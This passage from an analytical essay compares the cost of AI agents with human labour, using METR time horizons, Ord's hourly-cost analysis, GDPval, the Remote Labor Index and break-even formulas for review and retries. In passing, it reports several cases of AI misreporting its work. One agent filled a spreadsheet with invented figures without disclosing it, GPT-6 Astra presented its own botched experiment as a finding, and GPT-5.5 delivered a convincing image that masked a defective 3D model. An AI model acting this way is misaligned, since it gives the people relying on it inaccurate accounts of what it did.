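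The gap between 21 cents and $50 is not all profit. The speeds are for a chip that is always busy, and they may not apply to a model as large as GPT-6 Astra, which would produce fewer tokens from the same hardware. OpenAI also has to pay for research, training, staff and idle capacity.

O'Shei provides a better indication, reporting that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, earns $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spends on compute, implying that compute accounts for about 48 cents of each dollar customers pay. If OpenAI's ratio were the same, the $15 task would involve about $7.20 of compute. The ratio is an average for the whole company, and if it includes the cost of training new models, the hardware cost of answering a paying customer is lower.

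The markup can change quickly. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the industry's prices don't cover its costs. That could be consistent with Anthropic's $2.08, because a company can earn more than it spends on compute and still lose money after its other costs.

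If Phillips is right, investors are paying part of the customers' bills. A firm comparing costs today should still use the price it pays, but before it reorganises its work around agents, it should check how large a price increase it could afford. For the $480 task, the inference bill could rise from $15 to $360 before the firm stopped saving money, so a tripling of token prices would make little difference. If an agent needed $200 of tokens for the same task, a doubling of prices would push the bill above that $360 limit.

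## What AI agents charge for work that takes a person an hour

The earlier examples of the $12 and $300 agents showed that an agent's hourly rate is a poor guide to its cost. Real agents differ from people in speed as widely as the agents in those examples. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed people and agents on office tasks and found that the agents took 88.3% less time on tasks where both succeeded. At that speed, an agent would finish the four-hour, $480 task in about 28 minutes.

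An agent's running time isn't a stable measure of its cost either. It may run several copies of itself at once, or sit idle while a slow test finishes, and providers bill for tokens whatever the clock shows. Analysts therefore divide an agent's bill by the time a person would have needed:

*cost per human-hour = inference cost of the task / hours a skilled person needs for it*

If the tokens for the $480 task cost $15, the agent costs $3.75 per human-hour, however long it ran. The cost ratio is the same $15 divided by the person's full cost of $480, or about 3%.

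Both measures depend on whose hours are counted. METR timed a maintainer and a contractor on the same bug fix. If an agent charged $1 for that fix, the rate would be $12 per maintainer-hour but only 74 cents per contractor-hour.

METR also uses human time to measure what agents can do. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since overtaken, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. According to METR (2026), the horizon is the amount of human labour an agent can replace, although people often take it to mean how long the agent can work alone. Horizon estimates have historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

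### Ord's hourly cost

In December 2025, Ord asked whether the cost of reaching longer horizons had grown even faster than the horizons themselves, which had grown exponentially for about seven years. Over that period, models had become about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains had offset some of this growth, but nobody had published how much. If the cost of the longest tasks was rising faster than their length, the best agents would be getting more expensive relative to people. Ord compares such agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than what is practical.

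Ord proposes measuring an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% horizon, divided by that horizon. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether costs double faster than horizons, in which case the hourly cost rises. Suppose horizons double every three months, which multiplies them by 16 in a year. If the cost per task doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold over that year and the hourly cost halves. If it doubles every two months, it grows 64-fold and the hourly cost quadruples.

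To find the best result a model can achieve, METR lets it keep working until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer, so METR's total spending on a model can be many times what the result required. Ord therefore used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the horizon each agent reaches against the money it may spend per task.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Doubling both the budget and the horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. The curve for human engineers roughly follows one of these lines, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then flatten, because extra tokens eventually stop helping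 much.

Ord marks two points on each agent's curve. The "sweet spot" is where a line of constant hourly cost just touches the curve, and it gives the lowest hourly cost the agent ever achieves. The saturation point is where the curve has become so flat that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. If *T(c)* is the horizon at a budget of *c*, these are:

*hourly cost = c / T(c)*

*sweet spot: d ln T / d ln c = 1*

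*saturation point: d ln T / d ln c = 0.1*

The sweet spot is where the average dollar buys the most horizon. Ord describes it as the point where diminishing returns set in, though each extra dollar starts to buy less extra horizon slightly before that. The saturation point is arbitrary, as Ord admits, but it is closer to the performance METR reports in its headline figures.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human-hour |
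|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon, 1.5 hours | $350 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |

The budget per task is the hourly figure multiplied by the horizon. GPT-5 needed about $9.75 per task to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach two hours. The extra 75 minutes therefore added about $230, or $184 per extra hour, which is more than an engineer costs. At its full horizon, o3 needed $525 for a task that an engineer would do for $180, and it would still fail half the time.

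Across the models on the chart, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spots and at the saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable inference spending accounts for part of METR's trend. If so, agents will be too expensive to use when they first reach a given horizon, and practical use will fall further and further behind the longest horizons agents have reached.

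This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The correlation was weak, the chart covered only a few models, and Ord compared costs with horizons rather than release dates, so the analysis didn't directly measure change over time. The prices are also doubtful, because METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from those of o1, an earlier and particularly expensive model. Ord suspects that the true figures are several times lower. If the estimate for o3 were three times too high, its cost would fall from $350 to $117, just under the engineer's rate.

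### The cost of runs that succeed

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, the critic took the tasks it had completed that were about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's horizon, estimated the inference cost of each from the number of tokens, and divided that by what a person would have cost. Ord commented on a draft, though that doesn't imply agreement.

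For the leading models, the typical cost ratio was about 3% and showed no upward trend as horizons lengthened from minutes to hours. At 3%, inference for the $480 task would cost $14.40, or $3.60 per human-hour. That is about a hundredth of Ord's figure for o3 at its full horizon.

On this account, bills have risen because agents do longer tasks. If an agent always costs 3% of what an engineer would, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and a sixteen-hour task costs $57.60. The cost of the engineer also rises sixteenfold.

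The critic also asked what would happen to METR's trend if firms refused to pay more than a small fraction of the human cost. This requires a stricter horizon, the longest task for which

*P(agent completes the task) × P(cost is under the cap, given that it completes it) ≥ 0.5*

Suppose an agent completes 60% of four-hour tasks. If 90% of those successes cost less than the cap, the agent completes 54% of all the tasks under the cap, and four hours is within the affordable horizon. If only 80% do, the share falls to 48% and four hours is outside the horizon. The critic estimated the two probabilities separately because agents complete fewer of the longer tasks, but the ones they complete are more likely to fall under the cap.

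From 2024 onwards, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under caps ranging from a quarter to one thirty-second of the human cost, about as fast as with no cap. The tightest cap would be $15 on the $480 task. It ruled out some expensive models entirely, but enough recent models stayed under it to continue the trend. This suggests that heavy spending was not driving the progress.

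### A long task's budget divided by a shorter horizon

The critic attributes most of the disagreement to how Ord calculates hourly cost, which is by dividing the budget in METR's chart by the time horizon. That budget is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and a run that hasn't finished within it counts as a failure. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures on tasks of every length, so successes on long tasks raise it too. The budget therefore has to be large enough for tasks much longer than the horizon.

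Ord's method can give a higher hourly cost than an agent spends on any task it completes. If an agent spent exactly $2 per human-hour on every success, it might, with unlimited money, complete most one-hour tasks and some four-hour tasks, with the fitted curve crossing 50% at 1.6 hours. If METR then capped spending at $3.20, enough for a 1.6-hour task, all the four-hour successes would become failures because they cost $8 each, and the fitted horizon would drop below 1.6 hours. The cap would have to rise to $8 to restore it, so Ord's method would give $8 / 1.6 = $5 per hour.

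The gap is larger in the records. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Assuming a typical task length of 1.5 hours, the successes cost about $0.86 per human-hour. Dividing a $10 budget by a 1.6-hour horizon gives $6.25 per human-hour, about seven times as much. The mismatch between a four-hour task and a 1.6-hour horizon explains a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of about three is presumably because the budget has to cover unusually expensive successes, while the median is the cost of a typical one.

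The critic found that this method overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model. Because the error varies this much, it could create or hide a trend, which an error of constant size would not do.

The objection seems right about what a firm would pay, because providers charge for the tokens an agent uses, not its budget. Ord's figures are more useful for deciding how large a budget an agent needs when the difficulty of a task isn't known beforehand. They would also be closer to actual spending if an agent used its whole budget whenever it failed. Some agents do spend heavily on failed runs. When the critic included these runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, though it barely changed for most other models.

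### Which tasks the 3% leaves out

The critic acknowledges that counting only successes creates a selection problem. Among tasks of the same length, agents may succeed mainly at the ones that are cheap for them to do.

Suppose ten tasks each cost $480 when an engineer does them. Five are easy for the agent and cost $10 each. The other five would cost $100 each if the agent kept going long enough to solve them, but it gives up. The median successful run costs $10, about 2% of the engineer's cost. If the agent could finish all ten tasks, the average would be $55, or about 11%. A firm that expected the agent to do the whole batch at 2% would have underestimated the price and would be left with five unfinished tasks.

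The critic repeated the measurement at the 80% horizon, where the agent completes most of the tasks and its successes are less skewed toward easy ones. The ratios were still well below 1 and showed no upward trend, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive. This makes it unlikely that selection hides a rising trend, but the 3% figure could still be too low for an ordinary mix of work.

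Errors in the prices may have the opposite effect. METR's records mostly gave only the total number of tokens, not how many the model read and how many it wrote, so the critic priced every token at the average of the input and output rates. This can overstate the cost, because agents often read far more than they write. The earlier example of a million tokens read and a hundred thousand written costs $15 at GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, but would appear to cost $33 at the average rate of $30 per million. The critic's estimates were reasonably close to the exact costs for the few runs where METR had recorded them, so errors of this size may not be typical.

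The exact cost ratio matters less than how far it is from the break-even level. For the $480 task, the $360 threshold is a ratio of 75%. If selection had made the ratio look four times too low and the true figure were 12%, the agent would cost about $58. But at Ord's figure of $120 per hour for GPT-5, the ratio would be 100%, and the firm would lose money on every task even if the agent never failed.

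Ord's evidence for a rising trend depends largely on o3 and GPT-5, the models with the least reliable prices. The reply's evidence on the trend up to early 2026 is stronger because it covers more models, including newer ones, and measures what they cost to run. Neither analysis held constant the software METR gave each model for using tools, and differences in that software can change how many tokens a task takes.

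### People and agents on the same tasks

Wang and colleagues provide a check that doesn't depend on METR's tasks or an assumed salary. They hired 48 freelancers through Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task when it ran on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4.

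| Comparison | Machine cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, successful runs near the horizon | Varies | Varies | About 3% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | $0.94 | $24.79 | 3.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | $2.39 | $24.79 | 9.6% |
| GDPval, GPT-5 | About $0.77 | $361 | 0.2% |
| Buildrix, against eight hours at $120 | $0.58 | $960 | 0.06% |

The ratios differ by a factor of about 160, and much of that difference comes from the human costs used. Freelancers' fees are real prices, but $24.79 would pay for only about twelve minutes of the example engineer's time. If the same work cost twice as much in-house, the ratios would halve. The Buildrix ratio uses the shortest time that engineers reported, and a longer time would make it even smaller. In every comparison, inference costs less than a tenth as much as human labour, before counting the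 cost of any checking.

Wang and colleagues also show that such a ratio can mislead on its own. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and the average costs of $0.94 and $2.39 are per attempt, so they include the tasks the agents got wrong. One agent couldn't read the figures in scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers and didn't disclose this.

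The freelancers were allowed to use AI, and about a quarter of their recorded workflows involved it. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its output. The slower group may also have been less skilled to begin with, which could explain some of the slowdown. Both models with cost figures are now old, and the success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

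### The falling price of a fixed ability

Once an AI model has a particular ability, the cost of that ability drops quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 13-fold a year. The full analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), follows the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023, and finds that it fell by an average of 47% a quarter.

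In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. The cost in this example fell more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

The cost of achieving a given test score falls fastest when a model first reaches that score, at a rate of 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Costs also fall faster for mathematics tests (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). Epoch AI had earlier estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability.

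Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline than the 13-fold annual fall, which is a 92% drop. Using 21,024 list prices, Zhu estimates that the price of a token for models of equal ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%.

Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers all models on sale, including those that cost far more than they need to. Epoch AI also measures the cost of an answer, which falls when a model needs fewer tokens, even if the price per token stays the same. For a firm that shops around, the cost of an answer is the more relevant measure.

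The cost of a completed piece of work would be a better measure still. Zhu tried to measure it and couldn't establish any decline at constant quality, but the data were too limited for this to count against the 13-fold figure. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest for their ability. But Epoch AI's tests consist of exam questions and puzzles, and the cost of a four-hour engineering task could fall at a different rate.

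The falling price of a given test score may also overstate how quickly ability is getting cheaper, since a cheap new model may score well partly because the questions were in its training data. Of nine tests that Zhu could examine, six showed patterns consistent with models having been trained on the material.

### Cheap old abilities and expensive new ones

In Zhu's data, the price of a given level of ability fell even though the average list price of the tested models rose by about 7% a year. The fall came mainly from new models that offered the same ability for less. Half of the index's total fall occurred in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered it. Prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. A firm will therefore see little of the decline if it keeps using the same model, and may see none if it always switches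 to the newest and best.

Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares AI pricing to car pricing, where last year's model loses value while the new one sells at full price. The comparison suits software work well, because a firm that gave agents one-hour tasks last year and eight-hour tasks this year may pay more per task, even if the one-hour tasks now cost almost nothing.

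Falling prices also limit how much Ord's argument would matter if the hourly figures were correct. Suppose an agent first manages 1.5-hour tasks at $350 per human-hour, as o3 does in Ord's analysis. The price has to fall by a factor of 2.9 to match the engineer's $120. The wait is

*ln(350 / 120) / ln(yearly fall)*

If costs fall 13-fold a year, the wait is about five months. It is a little over eight months at the 4.7-fold rate Epoch AI found for older abilities, and about two years at Zhu's 40% a year. The wait would grow if each new record were more expensive than the last. If the hourly cost of new records tripled every year while existing abilities became 13 times cheaper, the wait would lengthen by about five months each year. With a cost ratio of 3%, there would be no wait.

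Some work has no AI price yet because no model tested on it has done it well enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on the group's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general ability.

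## Counting failed attempts and human checking

A firm that gives the $480 task to an agent pays for the attempt whether or not it works, and then pays someone to find out. If the attempt failed, the engineer does the task after all. The expected cost is

*c + r + (1 − p)h*

where c is the cost of the attempt, r the cost of reviewing the result, p the chance that the result is acceptable and h the cost of having the engineer do the whole task. The agent saves money if this total is less than h, which happens when

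*p > (c + r) / h*

For the agent to be cheaper than an engineer, its success rate has to be higher than the combined cost of the attempt and the review, divided by the engineer's cost.

If the tokens cost $15 and the engineer can check the result in half an hour ($60), the break-even success rate is 75 / 480, or about 16%, leaving out instructions and set-up. An agent that failed on five tasks out of six would still save the firm a few dollars per task. If checking takes two hours ($240), the break-even rate rises to 53%.

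| Review time | Break-even if an attempt costs $15 | Break-even if the agent is free |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 16% | 12.5% |
| Two hours | 53% | 50% |

Making the agent free barely changes either figure, but cutting the half-hour check to fifteen minutes would lower the break-even rate from 16% to about 9%.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt has no value. Often, though, the engineer can repair it for less than the cost of starting again, and the repair cost then replaces h in the last term. The attempt and the review cost $75, so the firm saves money as long as repairs average less than $405, even if the agent never produces an acceptable result by itself.

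A firm can also try the agent again before calling in the engineer. A second attempt costs c + r and has the same chance of saving h, so it saves money on average under the same condition as the first. At a 50% success rate, one attempt followed by the engineer if it fails costs $315 on average, while repeating until the agent succeeds costs (c + r) / p, or $150. This reasoning holds only if a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. If the agent always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the other half, every attempt after the first failure wastes $75.

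### Review and redoing in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues costed the GDPval tasks with the same formula. To get the $361 average, they multiplied the time experts said their tasks had taken (404 minutes on average) by median wages, after other professionals had checked the reports. They based the $86 review on how long graders took the first time they judged a task, which software recorded as 109 minutes on average. Since an attempt cost less than a dollar, the break-even success rate was about 24% for every model.

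| Model | How often graders preferred its work | Expert's cost ÷ cost with one attempt | Expert's cost ÷ cost with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A ratio above 1 means the model saves money. The three models above 24% save money, and repeated attempts increase the saving. GPT-4o is below 24%, so each further attempt adds to the loss.

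The last column uses the same success rate for every attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because people improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. But it could also be too optimistic, since a task that a model has failed once is probably harder than average.

The study's review cost may also be too high, because graders compared at least two pieces of work, which probably takes longer than checking one. The study also left out the cost of reviewing the expert's own work, though many firms would review it anyway. If a colleague normally spends half an hour checking the engineer's $480 task, the human cost rises to $540 and the agent's break-even rate falls from 16% to 14%.

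The definition of success matters more than any of these adjustments. The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic. A firm that accepted the rest would accept about 82% of GPT-5's work instead of 39%, and its average cost per task would fall from $307 to about $151.

Good instructions also take time to write, and GDPval's tasks came with unusually complete ones. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. An engineer who saves ten minutes by writing a vaguer request may therefore lose more than ten minutes to failed attempts.

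### Errors that review misses

So far the reviewer has caught every failure. If the reviewer instead misses a share m of them, and each missed error costs the firm D, the expected cost becomes

*c + r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)h + mD]*

If the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and the reviewer misses one failure in ten, two in every hundred tasks produce a faulty result that gets through. The agent saves about $319 per task before the damage from these errors is counted, so it loses money once a missed error costs more than about $15,900 on average ($319 / 0.02). The cost of a missed error varies widely, from far less than this for a wrong label on an internal chart to possibly far more for a fault that stops customers from paying.

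Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and measures it in time, dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. Only the extra errors count, because people make mistakes without AI too. Lijo applies the measure to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worthwhile only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

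A failed attempt can do damage beyond the time it takes to repair. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds reliability, compliance and reputational risks to the cost of an AI agent, and operational errors, absence and staff turnover to the cost of a person. The firm then gives the task to whichever is cheaper. This is a sensible way to lay out the decision, but the model includes no estimates of the risks, and a firm that guesses them badly could make either option look cheaper.

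### How much checking is worth paying for

Review cost and success rate are not really independent, since it makes sense to check less carefully when errors are rare. Lijo works out how much less. In the model, an error takes an average of κ minutes to find, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If drafts are wrong at a rate q, the reviewer should spend

*V = κ ln(q / q₀) minutes, where q₀ = κ / (D − R)*

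Here D is the number of minutes lost to a missed error, and R is the number of minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds. When the error rate is below q₀, checking takes more time than it saves.

Lijo's example assumes that an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. This puts q₀, the error rate below which checking is not worth the time, at about 0.85%. A reviewer should then spend about 16 minutes on a draft from a model that is wrong 20% of the time, and about 4 minutes if the model is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A better model therefore shortens the review but does not make the finished work more accurate until the model's own error rate falls below q₀ and the reviewer can stop checking. Showing with 95% confidence that a model has reached that point would take 352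 checked drafts without an error.

The exact figures depend on the assumed chance of finding an error, and Lijo shows that they change under other assumptions. But under those assumptions too, people who trust a model too much work faster and let more errors through.

Lijo tested how the error rate an AI reviewer is told to expect affects its checking. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong number. Under the time values in the reviewer's instructions, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. Adding a warning that the 3% was unverified made little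 difference.

Too much checking also wastes money. In another test, the reviewer checked every figure in 20 drafts from a cheaper model and found nothing to correct. The cheaper model and its reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Both tests used one AI reviewer whose instructions stated its costs, so they are weak evidence about how people check.

### Esposito and Zhang's adoption rule

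Economists can express the same comparison as a limit on computing. In the model of Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a task takes a person one hour at wage w. With AI, it takes k/γ units of compute, where k is the amount the task requires, including retries, and γ is how efficiently the AI uses it. It also takes v hours of human review and expected correction. If a unit of compute costs p_X (a price, unlike the success rate p), the firm uses AI when

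*p_X k/γ + vw ≤ w*

or, rearranged,

*k ≤ γ(1 − v)w / p_X*

The share v includes both human costs in the fallback formula. For the $480 task with a half-hour check and an 80% success rate, review takes 12.5% of the engineer's time and redoing failures takes another 20% on average, so v is 0.325. The firm can spend up to the remaining 67.5%, or $324, on compute. With a two-hour check, v is 0.7 and the limit is $144. If the success rate also falls to 50%, v reaches 1 and no compute price is low enough to make the agent worthwhile.

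Under this rule, automation could extend to tasks that need twice as much compute if the price of compute halved, the AI's efficiency doubled, or v fell from 0.7 to 0.4. When v is already 0.325, though, eliminating human work entirely would raise the compute limit by less than 50%, so cheaper compute becomes the more promising route.

Neither change affects the decision for a task that uses $15 of compute, because $15 is far below both limits. The rule leaves out any one-off cost of connecting the AI to the firm's systems, which would make adoption harder to justify.

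### How much agent work people accept

The success rate is the hardest number for a firm to find. Published figures range from almost zero to three-quarters, depending mostly on the type of work and the standard used to judge it.

One of the stricter tests is the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Human evaluators count an agent's work as a success only if it is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model reached 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the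 rate of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

Under the break-even rule, these rates are also the most that an attempt and its review can cost, as a share of the human cost. For a project that costs $480 when a person does it, the limit rose from $12 to $76 and then to $198 in about a year. Tokens and a half-hour check, at $75 together, would have been far over the limit in October 2025, just under it in mid-2026, and well under it by November.

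However, attempts at freelance projects can cost much more than $15. The Center for AI Safety allowed most models $50 per project but allowed Fable 5 $150 because its tokens were more expensive. If an attempt used the full $150, a firm with a 41.3% success rate could afford only $48 for review, or 24 minutes of the engineer's time.

The time allowed for checking may be too short, because some failures look like successes. One project was to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model and realistic images. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

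Automated review would be cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety found that its own automated judge was far too lenient with new models. After calibration on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. People would therefore have rejected at least 65% of the projects it passed. For Opus 4.8, the share was at least 56%. A firm relying on this judge would save most of the review cost but miss errors that human reviewers would catch.

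Success rates also depend heavily on whether a test gives partial credit. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but all of their outputs would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer would have to examine how the experiment worked to notice the mistake.

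For these tasks, the p in the formula was close to zero, not 65%. The 65% is more useful for estimating repair costs, since a draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save the engineer some work. How much it saves depends on whether the missing third is the difficult part, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models often met the easier requirements.

Models do much better when judged by a lower standard. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which people with experience of the jobs scored the work of 41 models on more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks. The models' work was minimally sufficient without human edits on roughly half to three-quarters of the tasks. This is consistent with the Remote Labor Index, since work that a manager would tolerate is often worse than what a professional would deliver.

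An average across many kinds of work is a poor guide to any one of them. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The break-even rule is more useful when a firm applies it to each type of task separately and gives the agent only the types that pass.

### Longer tasks and falling success rates

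Ord argued in 2025 that METR's results were consistent with a constant failure rate. On this view, an agent is as likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task as in the first, and its chance of success halves with every additional time horizon:

*p = 0.5^(t/T)*

where t is the length of the task in human hours and T is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would complete 25% of sixteen-hour tasks and 12.5% of 24-hour tasks. The human cost rises in proportion to length, but the number of attempts needed for one success doubles every eight hours. Beyond some length, the agent has to become more expensive than the engineer.

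The table extends the $480 example to longer tasks for an agent with this horizon. Tokens and review together cost $18.75 per human-hour, as in the four-hour task with the half-hour check, and the firm retries until an attempt succeeds.

| Task length | Engineer | Agent, constant failure rate | Agent, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $480 | $106 | $115 |
| 8 hours | $960 | $300 | $300 |
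| 16 hours | $1,920 | $1,200 | $925 |
| 24 hours | $2,880 | $3,600 | $2,008 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $24,000 | $6,365 |

With a constant failure rate, the longest task worth giving to the agent is

*t = T × log₂(h / (c + r))*

which is about 21 hours here. Free tokens would extend it only to 24 hours, while doubling the agent's horizon would extend it to 43. If review took half as long as the task itself, the limit would be about seven hours, and free tokens would raise it to eight.

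The constant failure rate is the weakest part of this argument, and Ord presented it as suggestive rather than proven. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found that a failure rate falling during the task fits about as well. His version raises the exponent t/T to a power of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The last column of the table uses 0.7, which moves the break-even length from 21 hours to 33. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. The two versions differ most on long tasks, where there are few measurements to test them.

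The average failure rate can fall as runs go on even if agents don't improve as they work and the rate on each task is constant. If some tasks are easy for an agent and others are nearly impossible, it will fail early on many of the nearly impossible ones, so the runs still going after ten hours will mostly be on easier tasks.

Outside software, task length may not predict success at all. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, or slightly better. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some work in minutes that takes a person hours. In the MIT study, success declined only slightly with length. On GDPval, however, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. So the decline METR found on longer tasks is probably real for software, but a firm shouldn't assume success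 will fall at the same rate in other work.

Even with a constant failure rate, no sensible firm would pay the $24,000 in the table. If the firm tries the agent once on the 40-hour task and gives the task to the engineer if the agent fails, it spends about $5,400 on average, or $600 more than using the engineer from the start. It could also divide the work. Three eight-hour tasks cost $900 in total, compared with $3,600 for a single 24-hour task, because a failure in one part doesn't ruin the others. Someone has to plan the parts and fit them together, but the firm could spend more than 16 hours of the engineer's time on that before it became cheaper to have the engineer do the whole task.

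## Set-up costs, scale and partial automation

The cost of the $480 task includes $30 for set-up, assuming that set-up costs $3,000 a year and the firm spreads it over a hundred tasks. Set-up involves connecting the agent to the firm's systems, gathering data and examples, testing the results and training the staff. Most of this work takes about as long for ten tasks as for ten thousand, so the set-up cost per task falls as the number of tasks rises.

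Before set-up, the saving on each task is

*s = ph − c − r*

where p is the success rate, h the engineer's cost for the task, c the cost of the attempt and r the cost of instructions and checking. With an 80% success rate, $15 of tokens and $90 of the engineer's time, the saving is $384 − $15 − $90 = $279. The smallest yearly workload that pays is then

*N = (aF + M) / s*

where F is the one-off cost, M is yearly upkeep, and a converts the one-off cost into equal annual payments, as in the formula for the server.

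### A small firm and a large firm

Suppose that integration takes 200 hours of an engineer's time, preparing data and examples takes 80, and testing takes 120. At $120 an hour, this work costs $48,000. Each engineer who will use the agent also needs a day of training ($960), and upkeep takes 100 hours a year ($12,000). The set-up lasts three years, and the interest rate is 10%.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
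|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1 | 50 |
| Tasks per year | 100 | 5,000 |
| One-off cost | $48,960 | $96,000 |
| Set-up and upkeep per year | $31,700 | $50,600 |
| Set-up and upkeep per task | $317 | $10 |
| Full cost per task with the agent | $518 | $211 |
| Gain or loss per year | −$3,800 | +$1,344,000 |

At the same token price, the same agent loses money for the small firm but cuts the large firm's costs by more than half. The small firm would need 114 tasks a year to break even. Free tokens would lower that only to 108, while halving set-up and upkeep costs would lower it to 57.

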